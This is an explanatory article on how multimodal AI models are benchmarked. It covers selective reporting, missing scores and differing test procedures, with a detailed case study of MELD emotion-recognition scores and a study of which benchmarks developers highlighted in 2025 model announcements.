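# Selective reporting and missing scores in comparisons of multimodal AI models

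## How multimodal models are tested and compared

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, audio and video. It is omni-modal if it handles at least text, audio, and either images or video in one system. People test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with rules for scoring the answers. Developers publish some of the scores when they release a model, and others use them to compare it with competing models.

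Comparisons of multimodal models are less reliable than they look. Developers decide which results to publish, they often pick different tests, and two scores reported for the same benchmark may come from different procedures. Some of this is harmless, but some of it is selective reporting, which means publishing some results and withholding others depending on how good they are.

The current version of *A Survey on Multimodal Benchmarks* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2024), which covers work up to November 2026, counts 358 peer-reviewed multimodal benchmarks from 2024 onwards. Images appear in 243 of them, video in 73, audio in 27 and 3D scenes in six. The true total is higher, since the survey leaves out papers that weren't peer-reviewed and its search was not exhaustive. At least 283 of the benchmarks use fixed questions about fixed inputs.

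### From a test item to a score

MMAU is a benchmark of 10,000 multiple-choice questions about short clips of speech, music and everyday sounds. Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues (2024) split it into a main test of 9,000 questions and a "test-mini" of 1,000. One item in *MMAU mini*, a downloadable copy of test-mini, pairs an audio clip with the question "How many times does the telephone ring in the audio?" The options are 2, 4, 5 and 3, and the correct answer is 3.

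The tester first has to put the question in a prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. There is no standard wording. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four code libraries that all run GPQA-Diamond, a text-only test of 198 science questions. One library's prompt ends by telling the model to think step by step, another tells it to end with a line in a set format, and a third tells it to give just the letter of its answer. The libraries' default temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, ranges from 0 to 1.

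Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the tester can often set how much. In *VocalGrad*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) test whether audio models can detect a property such as pitch or loudness rising or falling in a clip. They set Google's Gemini 3 Flash to a "low" thinking level because they wanted to measure hearing without reasoning. A developer promoting a new model has good reason to choose the highest setting. Both choices are defensible, but they produce different scores.

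The model replies in text, which software called a parser has to turn into one of the answer choices. For the telephone item, the reply could be "3", "(D)", "The phone rings three times", or "I count 3 rings, possibly 4". A parser that searches only for letters finds no answer in "3", while one that searches for the wording of the options accepts "3" but misses "three". The last reply contains two of the options, so someone has to decide in advance how the parser should handle such cases.

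Testers use different rules to decide which answer a model gave. Sakshi and colleagues extract the key part of the reply with search patterns and match it to the text of an option. *The World is Not Mono* (2026), which covers audio models that locate sounds in space, searches for a letter and marks the answer wrong if there is none. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a test of whether audio models give in to a user's mistaken opinion, asks for the letter in a box and, if there is no box, takes the last valid letter in the reply. Ryu and Yanaka ask for a single word, "increase" or "decrease", but accept any reply that contains exactly one of the two. They loosened the rule because Gemini 3 Flash often answered in full sentences, and a stricter parser would have penalized it for the format of its replies. Epoch AI points out that a model that formats its answers badly can even score below random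 guessing.

Open-ended questions need a different scoring rule from multiple-choice questions. Testers often use a second language model as judge, and changing the judge may change every score. *MedMosaic* (2026), a benchmark of medical audio, uses GPT-5.1 to compare each open-ended answer with a reference answer, and caps the correctness score at 0.5 for any factual contradiction. In the survey by Li, Shao and colleagues, 312 benchmarks use fixed rules, 135 use a language model as judge and 20 use human raters; some use more than one method.

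Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Models can favour an option for its position in the list, so Sakshi and colleagues shuffle the options five times and take the answer the model picks most often. A model that picks the right answer twice and three different wrong answers once each gets the full point under this rule, but would get 0.4 if the five attempts were averaged. Sakshi and colleagues also try various prompts on the models and report the best results, which is fair between models only if each gets about the same number of tries.

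If each item scores 1 or 0, accuracy is the sum of the item scores divided by the number of items. Sakshi and colleagues average over all items at once (micro-averaging). The alternative is to average within each category first and then across categories, which can give a very different score. For example, if a test has 800 speech items and 200 music items, a model that gets 80% of the speech items and 40% of the music items right scores 72% by the first method and 60% by the second.

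Any such score also has a margin of error, because a different sample of questions would have given a slightly different result. For an accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) in either direction. *The World is Not Mono* uses a refined version called the Wilson interval. With 700 right answers out of 1,000, the margin is about 2.8 percentage points, so a two-point lead on a test the size of test-mini may well be due to chance. The formula covers only the variation that comes from the sample of questions, not from the prompt, the thinking level or the parser.

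### Who can run the test

Anyone can repeat the telephone question, because it and its answer can be downloaded. Test-mini is therefore a public benchmark, meaning that anyone can obtain and run its items and scoring rule. The main MMAU test is partly hidden. According to the *MMAU* code repository, the 9,000 questions and the audio are public but the answers are not, so to get a score, developers must submit their model's predictions to EvalAI, a website that marks them. The owner of a private benchmark also withholds the items, so nobody else can run it without permission.

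The usual reason for hiding a test is contamination, the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall the answer to a question it could not have worked out, and its score then overstates its ability. (Usage varies. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What We are Missing in Multimodal LLM Evaluation?*, call this "data leakage" and keep "contamination" for faulty labels and inadequate context.)

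Multimodal tests have a weakness of their own because they often reuse existing media. In the survey, 318 of the 358 benchmarks do so, and many test-mini clips come from AudioSet, a public collection of labelled sounds. A new question may therefore use a clip that the model was trained on, perhaps with its label. Withholding the answers does little to prevent this. Withholding the clips as well is safer, but outsiders then have to trust the owner's reported score.

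A model's score can be self-reported, meaning its developer published it, or rerun, meaning someone else ran the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, keeps its own results and those it collects from other sources in separate tables. It publishes most of the code for its own tests and runs GPQA-Diamond 16 times on most models. Its scores sometimes differ from those others report, and it often cannot tell why because the others did not publish their prompt and temperature.

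When a rerun disagrees with the developer's reported score, the rerun may be the one that is wrong. Outside testers often access a model through a hosting company, and Epoch AI found that some hosts returned errors or cut replies short. If the tester counts a failed request as a wrong answer, the host's faults lower the model's score. The developer's own service would be the natural reference, but testers with a private benchmark may hesitate to send their questions there.

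### Score tables and leaderboards

A score table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. An unreported result leaves an empty cell, and the table's coverage is the share of cells that are filled. *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026), a paper on a way of training audio models, includes a score table for four audio benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini Audio has a dash under MMSU, a test of spoken-language understanding. A column can also be nearly empty. LLM Stats' *MMAU* page, for example, lists only one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Few developers report a score on MELD, a test of emotion recognition.

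A leaderboard is a public ranking of models. The cheapest way to build one is to collect the scores that developers have published, as LLM Stats does. This can cover many models, but the leaderboard then has every gap in the published scores and every difference in how developers ran the tests.

Other organisations run the tests themselves, usually with an evaluation harness, which is software that runs benchmarks on many models with the same prompts, settings and scoring. Epoch AI does this for part of its collection. Organisers of scientific contests also run their own tests. The organisers of DCASE's *Audio-Dependent Question Answering*, a contest in answering questions about sound, scheduled the release of the final test set for 1 June 2026 so that entrants could not train on it beforehand. Running every test independently costs money and is possible only for models the tester can access.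 Epoch AI, for example, has no runs of its own for models that developers use only in-house.

A leaderboard can also rank models by users' votes instead of benchmark scores. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Meta tested models there privately before it released Llama 4. Because users write the questions, the ranking reflects what people actually ask, which fixed questions miss. But Li, Chen and colleagues warn that voters often prefer a fluent or long answer to an accurate one, and that developers may tune their models to win votes.

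### Four problems that look alike

Here is an invented score table for three models, in which each developer published the row for its own model. The private test belongs to Model A's developer. Five of the nine cells are filled, so coverage is 56%.

| | Public test 1 | Public test 2 | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 71 | 64 | 88 |
| Model B | 69 | | |
| Model C | | 66 | |

If Model C's developer never ran public test 1, the table has an empty cell for that score. Nobody knows the score, so nobody can compare Model C with the other models on that test.

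Model B's developer ran public test 2, scored 41, and did not publish the result. Readers can't tell this gap from the other one, but it does more harm because averaging the published scores on the two public tests puts B (69) ahead of A (67.5). With the missing 41 included, B's average is 55.

On public test 2, Model C seems to beat Model A by 66 to 64, but if C's developer used only the short clips, the two scores come from different procedures and the lead means very little. Real cases are easy to find. *Alignment Is All You Need* runs MMAU-Pro, a harder successor to MMAU with recordings of up to ten minutes, only on items under one minute. The paper states this restriction openly, but it easily gets lost when somebody copies the score into another table. EvalScope, an evaluation harness, runs MMAU by default on test-mini with exact matching, whereas Sakshi and colleagues took a vote over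 five orders. In May 2025 MMAU's developers also revised about a quarter of the questions and answers and asked people to cite the new version by name. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), on reasoning in audio models, names the release it uses for this reason.

Model A's score of 88 on the private test may be correct, but no outsider can rerun the test, see its questions or fill in the two empty cells below the score.

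These distinctions matter because each problem needs a different fix. An outsider with access to Model B can run public test 2 and fill in the missing score, whatever the reason it was missing. Running Models A and C through the same harness would show whether the difference between 66 and 64 holds up. An outsider can't check the 88 without the owner's help.

An empty cell in a comparison table is not evidence of bad faith. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a benchmark for omni-modal models, notes that release notes for leading models typically report only some of the tests that pair two kinds of data, and there are many ordinary reasons for this. The model may not accept audio, or the test may have come out after the model did or cost too much to run. The test may also have stopped being informative. One speaker in Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* gives most benchmarks only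 months before models reach the top of the scale, and Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* counts GPQA among those already used up. Even a developer who drops a poor result may sincerely think the test is faulty, and may be right. The table misleads readers just as much either way, but a charge of selective reporting needs some sign that the missing result existed, or that the unpublished results are worse than the published ones.

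## MELD: an emotion test that few developers report

MELD, the Multimodal EmotionLines Dataset, is a public benchmark of short clips from the American sitcom *Friends*. For each clip, a model has to pick the speaker's emotion from seven labels. Academic researchers use it heavily, and *Dynamic Fusion-Aware Graph Convolutional Neural Network for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) ranks it among the two most common datasets in its field. Developers of general-purpose multimodal models seldom report it, and the available scores for a single model differ by up to eight points.

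### What the test contains

*MELD* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018) builds on EmotionLines, an earlier set of *Friends* dialogues in which five crowd workers labelled each line from the transcript alone. Poria and colleagues matched each line to its video clip and asked three graduate students to label it again while watching the clip. They used the majority vote as the correct answer. The video helped with lines such as "This guy fell asleep!", which the crowd workers agreed wasn't neutral but couldn't assign to one emotion. The students saw an angry face, heard a high voice and chose anger.

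The dataset has 13,708 lines from 1,433 dialogues, with 9,989 lines for training, 1,109 for development and 2,610 for testing. An average line has eight words and lasts 3.6 seconds, and about 42% have fewer than five words. Short lines such as "yeah" or "okay" can express almost any emotion, which was the main argument for adding sound and pictures.

MELD treats one emotion as correct for each line, but the students who labeled the lines often disagreed. Poria and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.34 for EmotionLines. Given how common each label is, a kappa of 0.43 implies that any two students chose the same emotion only about 59% of the time. The team removed the 89 lines on which all three students differed, such as "Or, call an ambulance", which got one vote each for anger, surprise and neutral.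 By the same estimate, more than half of the remaining labels were decided by a vote of two to one. A new viewer would match the majority label somewhat more than 59% of the time, but nobody should expect a model to get close to 100%.

Some of the seven emotions are also much more common than others. The last column below shows the F1 score, explained in the next part, for the best model in the 2018 paper.

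| Emotion | Test lines | Share | F1 of the best 2018 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,256 | 48.1% | 77.4 |
| Joy | 402 | 15.4% | 54.4 |
| Anger | 345 | 13.2% | 43.7 |
| Surprise | 281 | 10.8% | 52.5 |
| Sadness | 208 | 8.0% | 34.6 |
| Disgust | 68 | 2.6% | 7.9 |
| Fear | 50 | 1.9% | 11.7 |

### Why accuracy and weighted F1 differ

For each emotion, recall is the share of lines with that emotion that the model identifies, and precision is how often the model is right when it predicts that emotion. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall, so it is high only if both are high.

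If *n* is the number of lines with a given emotion and *N* is the total, the two usual scores are:

- accuracy = the sum over emotions of (*n*/*N*) × *R*
- weighted F1 = the sum over emotions of (*n*/*N*) × 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

Accuracy is therefore a weighted average of recall. It ignores precision, so overusing the most common label can inflate a model's score. A program that answers "neutral" to everything gets 48.1% accuracy on MELD. Its F1 is 65.0 for neutral (100% recall, 48.1% precision) and zero for the other six emotions, so its weighted F1 is 31.3.

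Weighted F1 can also be higher than accuracy, for example if a model predicts "neutral" too rarely but is nearly always right when it does. A third metric, macro F1, counts all seven emotions equally, so the 50 fear lines matter as much as the 1,256 neutral ones. The best model of 2018 has a weighted F1 of 60.3 and a macro F1 of 40.3. Poria and colleagues used weighted F1, but many later testers have not, so a MELD score of 57 with no metric named could be accuracy, weighted F1 or macro F1.

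### One entry on the leaderboard

In June 2026, LLM Stats' *Meld* page listed one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, with a self-reported score of 0.570 and no verified result. The site listed 62 models for MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, and 56 for its harder successor.

This contrast exaggerates the neglect of MELD. MMMU requires only image input, whereas MELD in its usual form requires audio input, which fewer models accept. The site also lacks many published MELD scores. Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), which contains the 0.570, also gives scores for four other models. Kimi Team's *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, gives scores for five models. *AHELM* (2025), a project that runs the same tests on many audio models, gives scores for 14. Together, the three contain MELD scores for 20 different models, though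 most of these scores come from someone other than the model's developer.

### The same models under different testers

Several of these models appear in more than one of the three reports. The table converts all scores to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model and version | Tester | Score | Metric given with the score | Prompt given with the score | Training on MELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen Team (developer) | 57.0 | None | None | Unknown |
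| Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi Team (competitor) | 49.8 | None | None | Unknown |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | *AHELM* | 49.1 | Exact match | Lists the seven emotions, asks for one only | Unknown |
| Qwen2-Audio, version not given | Qwen Team (developer) | 55.3 | None | None | Unknown |
| Qwen2-Audio-base | Kimi Team (competitor) | 51.2 | None | None | Unknown |
| Qwen2-Audio-Instruct | *AHELM* | 26.0 | Exact match | As above | Unknown |
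| Kimi-Audio | Kimi Team (developer) | 59.1 | None | None | Yes, about 9 hours, two passes |

The two outside scores for Qwen2.5-Omni are less than a point apart, and both are more than seven points below Alibaba's. Chance does not explain the gap with Alibaba's score, because the margin of error is about 3.1 points for AHELM, which draws at most 1,000 items per test, and about 1.9 points for the full test set.

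I doubt the low score is explained by Moonshot's incentive to make a competitor look weak, because AHELM, which comes from two universities and Hitachi, reports nearly the same score. Moonshot's reruns of Qwen2.5-Omni are not uniformly low either. On the audio benchmark MMAU, its result for everyday sounds almost equals Alibaba's (67.6 against 67.9), though its results for speech (53.9 against 59.8) and music (62.2 against 69.2) are much lower.

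Prompt wording could account for part of the gap. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, ran OpenAI's GPT-audio on MELD with two prompts. The model got 58.0% of the lines right from the recording and transcript with a minimal prompt, and 54.0% with a longer prompt that added cues for each emotion and a rule for conflicts between words and voice.

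The treatment of badly formatted replies may matter as much. AHELM's prompt ends "Answer with only the emotion", but Qwen2.5-Omni tends to add a string of explanations after the emotion, which a strict parser would mark wrong. It is unclear how strict AHELM's parser was, because AHELM calls the metric "exact match" in its list of tests and "PEM", apparently short for pseudo-exact match, in its results. Jing and Laban instead left unusable replies out of the calculation. These made up 5.5% of GPT-audio's replies under the minimal prompt, and counting them as wrong would lower its score from 58.0% to about 55%.

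The metric is another possible cause, since Alibaba's 57.0 could be a weighted F1 score, while AHELM's 49.1 is the share of matching answers. Differences in prompt, parser and metric could easily produce an eight-point gap. Neither Alibaba nor AHELM reported enough detail with its score to show whether they did, so the gap remains unexplained and does not show that Alibaba's figure is wrong. Qwen2.5-Omni's weights are public, so an outsider could resolve much of this by scoring one set of replies in several ways.

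For Qwen2-Audio, the spread is 29 points, but the testers used different versions. Unlike the "base" version, the "Instruct" version was trained to follow instructions, but AHELM found that it still follows them poorly. When asked for only a transcript, it began with "The speech is in English, saying". Its MELD score of 26.0 is far below the score for always answering "neutral", and probably reflects the format of its replies more than how well it processes audio.

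Kimi-Audio's 59.1 raises a different problem, because Moonshot fine-tuned the model on MELD. Its list of training data includes nine hours of MELD audio, used twice. MELD's training lines add up to about 10 hours and the whole dataset to almost 14, so Moonshot most likely used only the training lines, as Poria and colleagues intended. This gives Kimi-Audio a large advantage over a model that has never seen the dataset, though it isn't contamination. Kimi-Audio could learn the voices of the six main actors, how the three student annotators separated neutral from mildly annoyed, and that "neutral" is the correct label about half the time.

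The nine-point lead of Moonshot's model over Qwen2.5-Omni therefore reflects both better audio understanding and familiarity with MELD, in unknown proportions. Alibaba reports the volume of its audio training data but doesn't name the datasets, so Qwen2.5-Omni may have had some of the same advantage. Moonshot's disclosure makes its score easier to discount than Alibaba's, which gives developers little incentive to disclose their training data.

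### Filling in the scores for OpenAI and Google

Anyone with paid access to a closed model can run MELD on it without the developer's cooperation. AHELM did this between February and June 2025 for models from OpenAI and Google. The table gives all its MELD scores, along with its scores on MUStARD, a test of whether a line from a sitcom is sarcastic. In the three systems marked "transcript only", one model transcribes the speech and the text version of GPT-4o then answers from the transcript.

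| System | MELD | MUStARD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe + GPT-4o (transcript only) | 57.3 | 56.4 |
| Whisper-1 + GPT-4o (transcript only) | 55.2 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe + GPT-4o (transcript only) | 54.1 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (002) | 51.6 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o Audio (December 2024) | 49.7 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 49.1 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025 preview) | 47.3 | 65.5 |
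| Gemini 1.5 Flash (001) | 47.1 | 55.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (001) | 46.9 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4o Audio (October 2024) | 45.6 | 59.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 44.3 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (002) | 42.5 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.3 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 36.8 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (May 2025 preview) | 34.0 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | 33.4 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio-Instruct | 26.0 | 20.9 |

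These models are old, but unlike the developers' own scores, these can be compared with each other. Every model got the same prompt, a temperature of 0 and one attempt per item.

Eleven of the 14 audio models score below the 48.1% that a program would get by always answering "neutral", though for four of them the shortfall is small enough to be chance. A model can recognise many of the angry and sad lines and still lose accuracy because it also labels as emotional some lines that the students called neutral. Its macro F1 could be far better than the program's. AHELM's single figure cannot distinguish such a model from one that guesses.

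### Does MELD test hearing or reading?

The three pipelines at the top of the table classify emotion from a transcript, without the audio. AHELM takes their success as a sign that the words in MELD often give the emotion away, and says that the test may need improvement. The same pipelines rank in the lower half on sarcasm, which depends more on tone and on how the speakers interact. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, one of the weakest models on MELD, ranks first on sarcasm.

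The original paper reported similar results. The best model of 2018, a network that tracks each speaker's state through a conversation, had a weighted F1 of 57.0 from text alone, 41.8 from audio alone and 60.3 from both. Poria and colleagues partly blamed the weak audio results on their methods for extracting information from sound, which were crude by today's standards.

AHELM's comparison is flawed because GPT-4o reads the transcript while a different model, GPT-4o Audio, listens to the clip. GPT-4o may simply be better at the task. Jing and Laban used one model for both, giving GPT-audio the transcript alone and then the transcript with the recording. They used 2,074 of the test lines, leaving out those with no words in their emotion dictionary, such as "Okay."

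| GPT-audio on MELD | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, minimal prompt | 59.7 | 47.9 |
| Transcript and recording, minimal prompt | 58.0 | 48.3 |
| Transcript, longer prompt | 60.6 | 48.7 |
| Transcript and recording, longer prompt | 54.0 | 46.9 |

Adding the voice lowered accuracy with both prompts, though macro F1 rose very slightly with the minimal one. But on eNTERFACE'05, in which people act out sentences written to express an emotion, adding the voice raised GPT-audio's accuracy from 84.7% to 87.3% with the minimal prompt and from 81.4% to 90.7% with the longer one.

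Jing and Laban's other measurements suggest that MELD is more than a reading test. From transcripts alone, GPT-audio gets about 60% on MELD and 82% on eNTERFACE'05. A simpler method, which matches the words' dictionary ratings to the typical ratings for each emotion, gets 19% and 73%. Jing and Laban conclude that emotion in MELD lies largely in the delivery and the context. They also found that when words and voice conflict, the recording corrects a misleading transcript in almost a quarter of cases.

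The two views are compatible. Sixty percent is only about 12 points more than a model would get by answering "neutral" every time, so the words help but often aren't enough to identify the emotion. The pipelines score higher mainly because the audio models do so badly. Some of the missing information is probably in the voice, and some in the face or the preceding lines, which a model given one audio clip doesn't receive. Some of the remaining error probably also comes from disagreement among the students, which no model could resolve.

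MELD also rewards a known weakness of audio models. Jing and Laban cite work by Chen and colleagues, who found that these models follow the words and default to "neutral" when the words are uninformative. MELD has many very short lines, nearly half of them neutral, so that default is often correct.

There is therefore a strong case against treating a single MELD score as evidence that a model can detect emotion in a voice, but a weaker case for abandoning the dataset. Developers can test whether a model gains anything from the voice, which matters for a voice assistant, by running it with and without the recording and reporting macro F1 as well as accuracy.

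### Which Qwen reports include MELD

In the Qwen2.5-Omni report of 2025, MELD is the only test of emotion in speech, and Alibaba's new model scores highest of the five listed, ahead of Qwen-Audio (55.7), Qwen2-Audio (55.3), WavLM-large (54.2) and MiniCPM-o (52.4). The evaluation list for the next model, Qwen3-Omni, omits MELD, as does Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), which claims leading results across 215 audio and audio-visual benchmarks and subtasks. Many of the 215 repeat the same transcription or translation test in another language. For audio understanding, the report uses three broad benchmarks (MMAU, MMAR and MMSU) and two on music.

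The cost of running MELD can't be the reason few developers report it. Its test set contains about 2.6 hours of audio, and Qwen3.5-Omni can take in more than 10 hours at once.

Alibaba may have left out a MELD score for Qwen3.5-Omni because the test is not much use for measuring progress between models. Over three generations, from Qwen-Audio to Qwen2.5-Omni, the reported score rose by only 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error. A suspicious reader might suspect instead that the newer models did no better than 57.0, or that the outside scores of 49 had made the old figure awkward, but no public evidence shows that Alibaba ran MELD on Qwen3.5-Omni at all.

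Alibaba also dropped tests on which its model had done well. The 2025 report includes VocalSound, a test of recognising coughs, laughs and similar sounds, on which Qwen2.5-Omni scored 93.7% even in Moonshot's rerun. It also includes GiantSteps, a test of musical tempo, on which Qwen2.5-Omni beat the only other model listed. The evaluation of Qwen3.5-Omni includes neither test. A company that was only hiding weak results would have kept both, so a general change of benchmarks seems the more likely reason.

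Either way, readers can no longer follow the Qwen models' progress on this task from one report to the next. Qwen3.5-Omni is publicly available through a paid service, so anyone willing to process 2.6 hours of audio can measure the missing score. To show progress, they would also have to rerun Qwen2.5-Omni with the same prompt and metric, because its score of 57.0 was published without either.

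## What 139 model announcements in 2025 chose to report

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded which benchmarks 11 developers highlighted when they announced new models in 2025. Across 139 releases, the developers highlighted 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release.

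### How the study counted

Baack and colleagues chose developers that did well on Chatbot Arena and that the Stanford AI Index, an annual review of the field, lists under "Notable Models". Seven are Western (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). Moonshot, the developer of Kimi-Audio, is not among them.

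For each release, the team read the main announcement, usually a press release or blog post. According to the page for its open dataset, *benchmarking cultures 25*, the team counted a benchmark only if the announcement named it and gave a score in a main table or figure. By this rule, 112 of the 139 releases highlighted at least one benchmark and 27 highlighted none.

The team then decided which names referred to the same test. They merged "HumanEval" with "HumanEval Pass@1", the same coding test with its metric spelled out, but kept tests separate if they worked in fundamentally different ways. LiveCodeBench, another coding test, changes over time, and announcements often omitted the version, so the team inferred it from the model's release date and the footnotes.

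Counting versions of a benchmark as one test or several affects how much developers seem to overlap. LLM Stats' *MMMU* page lists 62 models, while its *MMMUval* page treats the same benchmark's validation set as a separate test and lists four. Splitting versions makes developers seem to overlap less than they do, while merging them makes two developers seem to share a test even if they ran different versions of it.

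To rank the benchmarks by popularity, Baack and colleagues used a geometric mean:

popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases)

A simple count of releases would give more weight to developers that release many models. Suppose one developer highlights a test in 20 releases, while four developers highlight another test in a total of eight releases. The first test's score is √(1 × 20) ≈ 4.5 and the second's is √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, so the second ranks higher despite appearing in fewer releases.

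### A small common core

The table shows how some of the most popular benchmarks rank among different groups of developers and models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Overall | Western developers | Chinese developers | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Coding | 3 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
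| MMLU-Pro | Many academic subjects | 4 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| MMMU | College-level questions about images | 6 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 9 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

Even AIME 2025 appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most frequent benchmark appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Baack and colleagues don't state the total behind these percentages, but all three fit a total of 94 releases, rather than 139 or 112, probably because they counted different sizes of the same model as one release.

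If the total is 94, 44 announcements included AIME 2025. A reader who picks two announcements at random has about a 22% chance of finding an AIME 2025 score in both. The chance is about 6% for the tenth most common benchmark and about 2% for the fifteenth.

These figures measure comparability better than the headline figure of 63.2%, which gives an obscure test as much weight as a famous one. If ten developers all reported the same five tests and each added five of its own, 50 of the 55 tests (91%) would each be reported by only one developer, yet readers could compare all ten developers on the five shared tests. The real developers also have a common core, but it is small and patchy. About 17 of the 231 benchmarks appeared in announcements from at least six of the 11 developers.

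Language and region don't explain the lack of overlap. Some tests, such as C-Eval, are in Chinese, but developers within the same region also shared few benchmarks. Of the benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, 70.3% were highlighted by only one Western developer, and the equivalent figure for Chinese developers is 64.7%. Timing explains more, because 28.1% of the benchmarks came out during 2025, too late for models announced earlier in the year.

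### Image, audio and video tests

The dataset contains many multimodal benchmarks, but few are popular. Baack and colleagues sorted benchmarks by the abilities their creators claim to measure, and a benchmark could go into several categories. Their percentages imply that about 46 benchmarks test the understanding of images, audio or video, almost as many as the roughly 51 that test mathematics. Only two of those 46, MMMU and Humanity's Last Exam, are among the 15 most popular benchmarks, compared with ten of the mathematics tests. Neither tests audio or video, and most questions in Humanity's Last Exam are text only.

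The dataset includes these multimodal tests, among others:

| Type | Examples | What the first example asks of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Charts and documents | ChartQA, DocVQA, CC-OCR | Answer questions about a chart |
| Other images | CountBench, BLINK, HallusionBench | Count the objects in a picture |
| Video | Charades-STA, EgoSchema | Find the moment that a sentence describes |
| Speech and music | Common Voice 15, CoVoST2, FLEURS, GTZAN | Transcribe recorded speech |
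| Making and editing images | GenEval, GEdit Bench, ImgEdit | Draw the objects that a prompt describes |

Much of this variety is unavoidable because the study covers models that generate text, code, images, audio or video, and a speech benchmark such as Common Voice doesn't apply to an image generator. A fair measure of fragmentation would compare models that do the same job. This is difficult with the dataset, which records each model's size, country and access policy but not the types of input it accepts.

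The same gap makes it hard to interpret MMMU's ranks of 2nd among Western developers and 30th among Chinese ones. Some Chinese models, such as DeepSeek-V3.1, accept only text and can't take MMMU. The Chinese ranking is also based on four developers, and most benchmarks have so few mentions that one or two more announcements could move a test up many places.

Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus leads the LLM Stats list for MMMU with 86.0%, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 85.4%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL leads the list for the validation set. The rank of 30th therefore doesn't mean that Chinese developers avoid MMMU. The ranks show that Western developers were more likely to advertise an MMMU score in 2025, which could reflect the models they released as much as a preference for the test.

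### Do similar models share tests?

Small vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text, allow a closer comparison. In *On Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models*, Stevens collected the reported scores of such models, mostly with about eight billion parameters or fewer. They include Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B, InternVL3.5 8B, SmolVLM2 and models from the start-ups Perceptron, Moondream and Liquid. Stevens, who worked on the MMMU benchmark, concluded that the models' developers don't agree on which benchmarks matter most.

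Stevens contrasts developers of vision-language models with developers of large language models, whose new releases tend to focus on a familiar set of tests. Six of the ten tests that Stevens names for large language models are also in the top 15 of Baack and colleagues. Of the 13 that Stevens names for vision-language models, only MMMU is in the top 15. The others include VQAv2 and TextVQA for questions about images, OCRBench for reading text, POPE for hallucination and MathVista for visual reasoning.

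This suggests that multimodal tests are fragmented for reasons beyond the mixing of image generators with chatbots. But it is one researcher's judgement rather than a measure of overlap, and even these small models differ in what they do. Stevens notes that only Moondream and Perceptron's Isaac can mark objects with boxes or outlines, so their developers have reason to report tests that would be useless for the others.

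Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. For *vla-eval*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search 1,704 papers for results on 17 benchmarks, most of them in simulation, and a person reviewed every entry. They found 657 results for more than 509 models. Of these models, 81% had a result on only one benchmark, 6% had results on three or more, and only three models had results on five or more. In a table of 509 models and 17 benchmarks, 657 results would fill about 7.6% of the cells.

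There is a good explanation here other than hiding bad results. Most of these models need separate fine-tuning for each benchmark, and each benchmark has its own simulator and software, so a small team may reasonably stop after one. LIBERO, for example, needs Python 3.8, while ManiSkill2 needs Python 3.10.

The count also somewhat understates how much testing took place, because it leaves out tests on real robots and benchmarks outside the 17. Ai2's *Unified evaluation results for Vision-Language-Action models across robot simulation benchmarks*, the public leaderboard built from these results, warns that testing procedures still differ and that reported scores may not be directly comparable.

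Choi and colleagues drew on research papers rather than product announcements, so their count shows that coverage can be very low even where advertising plays little part. It doesn't confirm the figures for the 11 large developers, which have far more money and staff for testing.

### Advertised is not the same as disclosed

Developers often publish more results than they highlight. Baack and colleagues wanted to know what developers tell the general public, so they left out model cards (documents describing a model's abilities and risks), technical documentation and research papers. Their figures therefore don't measure how many results developers published in total.

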